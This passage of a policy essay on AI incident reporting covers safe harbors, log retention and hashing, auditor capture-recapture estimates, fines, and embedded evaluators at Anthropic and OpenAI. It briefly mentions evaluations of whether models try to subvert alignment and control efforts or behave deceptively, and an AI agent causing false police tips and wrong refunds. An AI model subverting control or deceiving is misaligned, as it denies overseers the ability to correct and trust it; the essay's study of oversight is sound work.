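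Evidence from other industries supports Thierer's concern about lawsuits. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms may deliberately keep fewer records when they expect reports to become evidence against them. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports. Physicians' intentions are only a rough guide to how AI companies would behave.

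Thierer's objection about burden is stronger against making companies write a full account of every minor fault than against requiring quarterly totals. Orrin's servers already count sessions, and its staff already review whatever the software flags. Limiting reports to critical incidents would not help anyone check a claim about common harms.

Some companies may also gain from compulsory reporting. Sean McGregor, the founder of the AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg Government that without good government statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm caused by the least responsible. A company with a low incident rate could distinguish itself if its rivals also had to publish their figures.

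Several proposals would protect companies that report. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests safe harbors against legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers pay a kind of bond when they join and get it back in stages as long as they take part in good faith. A company that stopped reporting would lose money without the government having to win a case against it. GovAI recommends trying safe harbors in pilot projects first, which seems wise given how little evidence there is from AI companies.

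A broad safe harbor could leave injured people without compensation. A narrower one would stop claimants from using a company's report, including its analysis of the cause, as evidence of fault, but they could still obtain the logs and question witnesses. The company would lose this protection if it reported late, made a false statement or failed to fix the problem.

Confidentiality alone may not persuade companies to volunteer more information. American railroads have a confidential scheme for reporting close calls, modeled on NASA's aviation system, but only 23 of about 800 railroads took part. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would suit AI, because AI developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical data.

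Researchers have found that few reporting systems succeed at both learning from mistakes and punishing them, because people tell an agency less when it can fine them. An AI scheme could separate the two by requiring companies to report to a regulator and letting engineers report confidentially to an agency with no power to punish anyone. The regulator would calculate incident rates from the compulsory reports alone.

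### Checking the results

A safe harbor gives companies less reason to hide incidents, but auditors still have to check what companies file, and they need logs that go back far enough to do so. Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its cybersecurity cases, so a company that deleted its logs after 90 days could never have found a similar case. A reasonable rule might require companies to keep all logs for one year and those connected with an incident for five years, the same period that California requires developers to keep the unredacted versions of their safety documents.

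Companies could send the regulator a cryptographic hash of each day's logs, which is a short code calculated from their contents. Any later edit to the logs would produce a different hash, so tampering would be detectable. The regulator would not need to store the logs or read any customer's messages.

Auditors who read a random sample of sessions would seldom find a rare incident. They could learn more by planting fake incidents, which the company could not prepare for, and by comparing the company's list of incidents with an independent one.

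Suppose that in a year Orrin's software finds six incidents, shops report ten, and two appear on both lists. The software found two of the shops' ten, or 20%. If it also found 20% of all incidents, there were about 30:

6 × 10 ÷ 2 = 30

The two lists contain only 14 different incidents, so about 16 went unnoticed. An overlap of two is too small for a precise estimate. The estimated total is also probably too low, because the most obvious incidents tend to appear on both lists. Even so, the auditor would know that Orrin's count of six was incomplete.

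This method depends on victims recognizing that an AI agent was responsible. Philadelphia police, for example, had no way to tell when they received a false homicide tip. GovAI's recommendation on identifying agents would therefore help auditors as well as victims.

Employees may be the only people who know that a company has left a type of incident out of its count. They need a way to tell the regulator without first telling their employer, and protection from dismissal if they do. Fear of reprisal persists even in anonymous systems, according to Wei and Heim, so an anonymous form is not enough. California's frontier AI law already protects some whistleblowers, but a registry law would have to cover staff at companies like Orrin, which do not train frontier models.

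### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators began working inside two leading developers in late 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools. When METR earlier reviewed Anthropic's risk report, Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review. Under the new arrangement, Anthropic cannot veto reports, but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

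Those redactions can be extensive, as they were in METR's November study of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A law could require such a table from every auditor, so readers would at least know what kind of evidence was missing.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire taking part. They publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert efforts to align or control them. Apollo also has the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*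 describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behavior such as deception and manipulation.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that critics said this fell short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

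The approval rule seriously weakens the detection of concealment, since a company is unlikely to approve the employee who would reveal it. But Apollo and Transluce are studying how models behave and how well OpenAI tests them, not whether OpenAI has counted incidents correctly. An auditor of incident reports would need the power to choose which logs to examine, cover the whole reporting period and interview anyone, and the company could not be free to end the arrangement. Illinois's compulsory audits, which start in 2028, are closer to this than the voluntary pilots.

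### Overdue lists and fines

The table compares existing systems with the two duties described here.

| System | Trigger | Exposure reported? | Public access | Can outsiders detect a missing report? | Penalties imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US trial registry | Due date, usually one year after the trial's primary completion | Yes, number of participants | Summary results | Yes | Eight formal notices and no fines by July 2026 |
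| Voluntary AI databases | Somebody submits or publishes a story | No | Most entries | No | None possible |
| Federal vehicle crash reports | A qualifying crash | No | Individual reports, partly redacted | Rarely | Cruise paid $1.5 million to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine |
| Frontier AI laws | A serious incident | No | Anonymized summaries at most | No | None known by early December 2026 |
| Proposed AI registry | A serious incident or near miss, and the end of each quarter | Yes | Quarterly results and short incident reports | Yes, for quarterly results | Not applicable |

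The trial registry is the only existing system in which outsiders can routinely detect missing reports, yet the FDA has fined nobody. One reason is that its staff must establish case by case whether the law covers a trial. An AI registry could avoid this by making each company declare at registration that the law applies and when its results are due. Software could then publish a daily list of overdue results, showing each company's name and how many days late it is. A company that believed it was listed by mistake would have to explain why, whereas the FDA has to build a case before it can act.

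Detection also determines how large a fine has to be. Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a company an amount *L* in lawsuits and lost business. If it hides the incident, it has a chance *p* of getting caught, and would then pay both *L* and a fine *F*. For a company that cares only about money, reporting is cheaper if:

*F* > *L* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*

An incident might cost a company $5 million whether the company reports it or is caught hiding it. If the chance of getting caught is 10%, the fine has to exceed $45 million to deter hiding, far above California's maximum of $1 million per violation. If the chance is 90%, a fine of about $560,000 is enough. Regulators can therefore achieve more by improving audits than by modestly raising fines.

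Overdue quarterly results are certain to be noticed, so the fine for lateness can be small as long as it is automatic. It could start after a single warning and grow each day, and companies could appeal it. A share of revenue would be fairer than a flat amount, because $10,000 a day could ruin Orrin but would be trivial for a frontier developer.

False results are harder to detect and need a heavier penalty. For deliberate falsehoods, the penalty could include criminal charges and suspension of the registration the company needs to operate the system. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than its fines did. Suspension would also cut off every shop that relied on Orrin's agent, so a regulator should reserve it for deliberate concealment or continuing danger.

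Securities regulators could also require public reports without a new agency, by extending the rule on material cybersecurity incidents at listed companies to AI incidents. Companies that misled investors would face existing penalties. But the rule would not cover private companies, and few incidents would be large enough to matter to investors. A false police tip or a few hundred wrong refunds would not have to be disclosed. A disclosure about one incident also would not show how often the system had worked safely.
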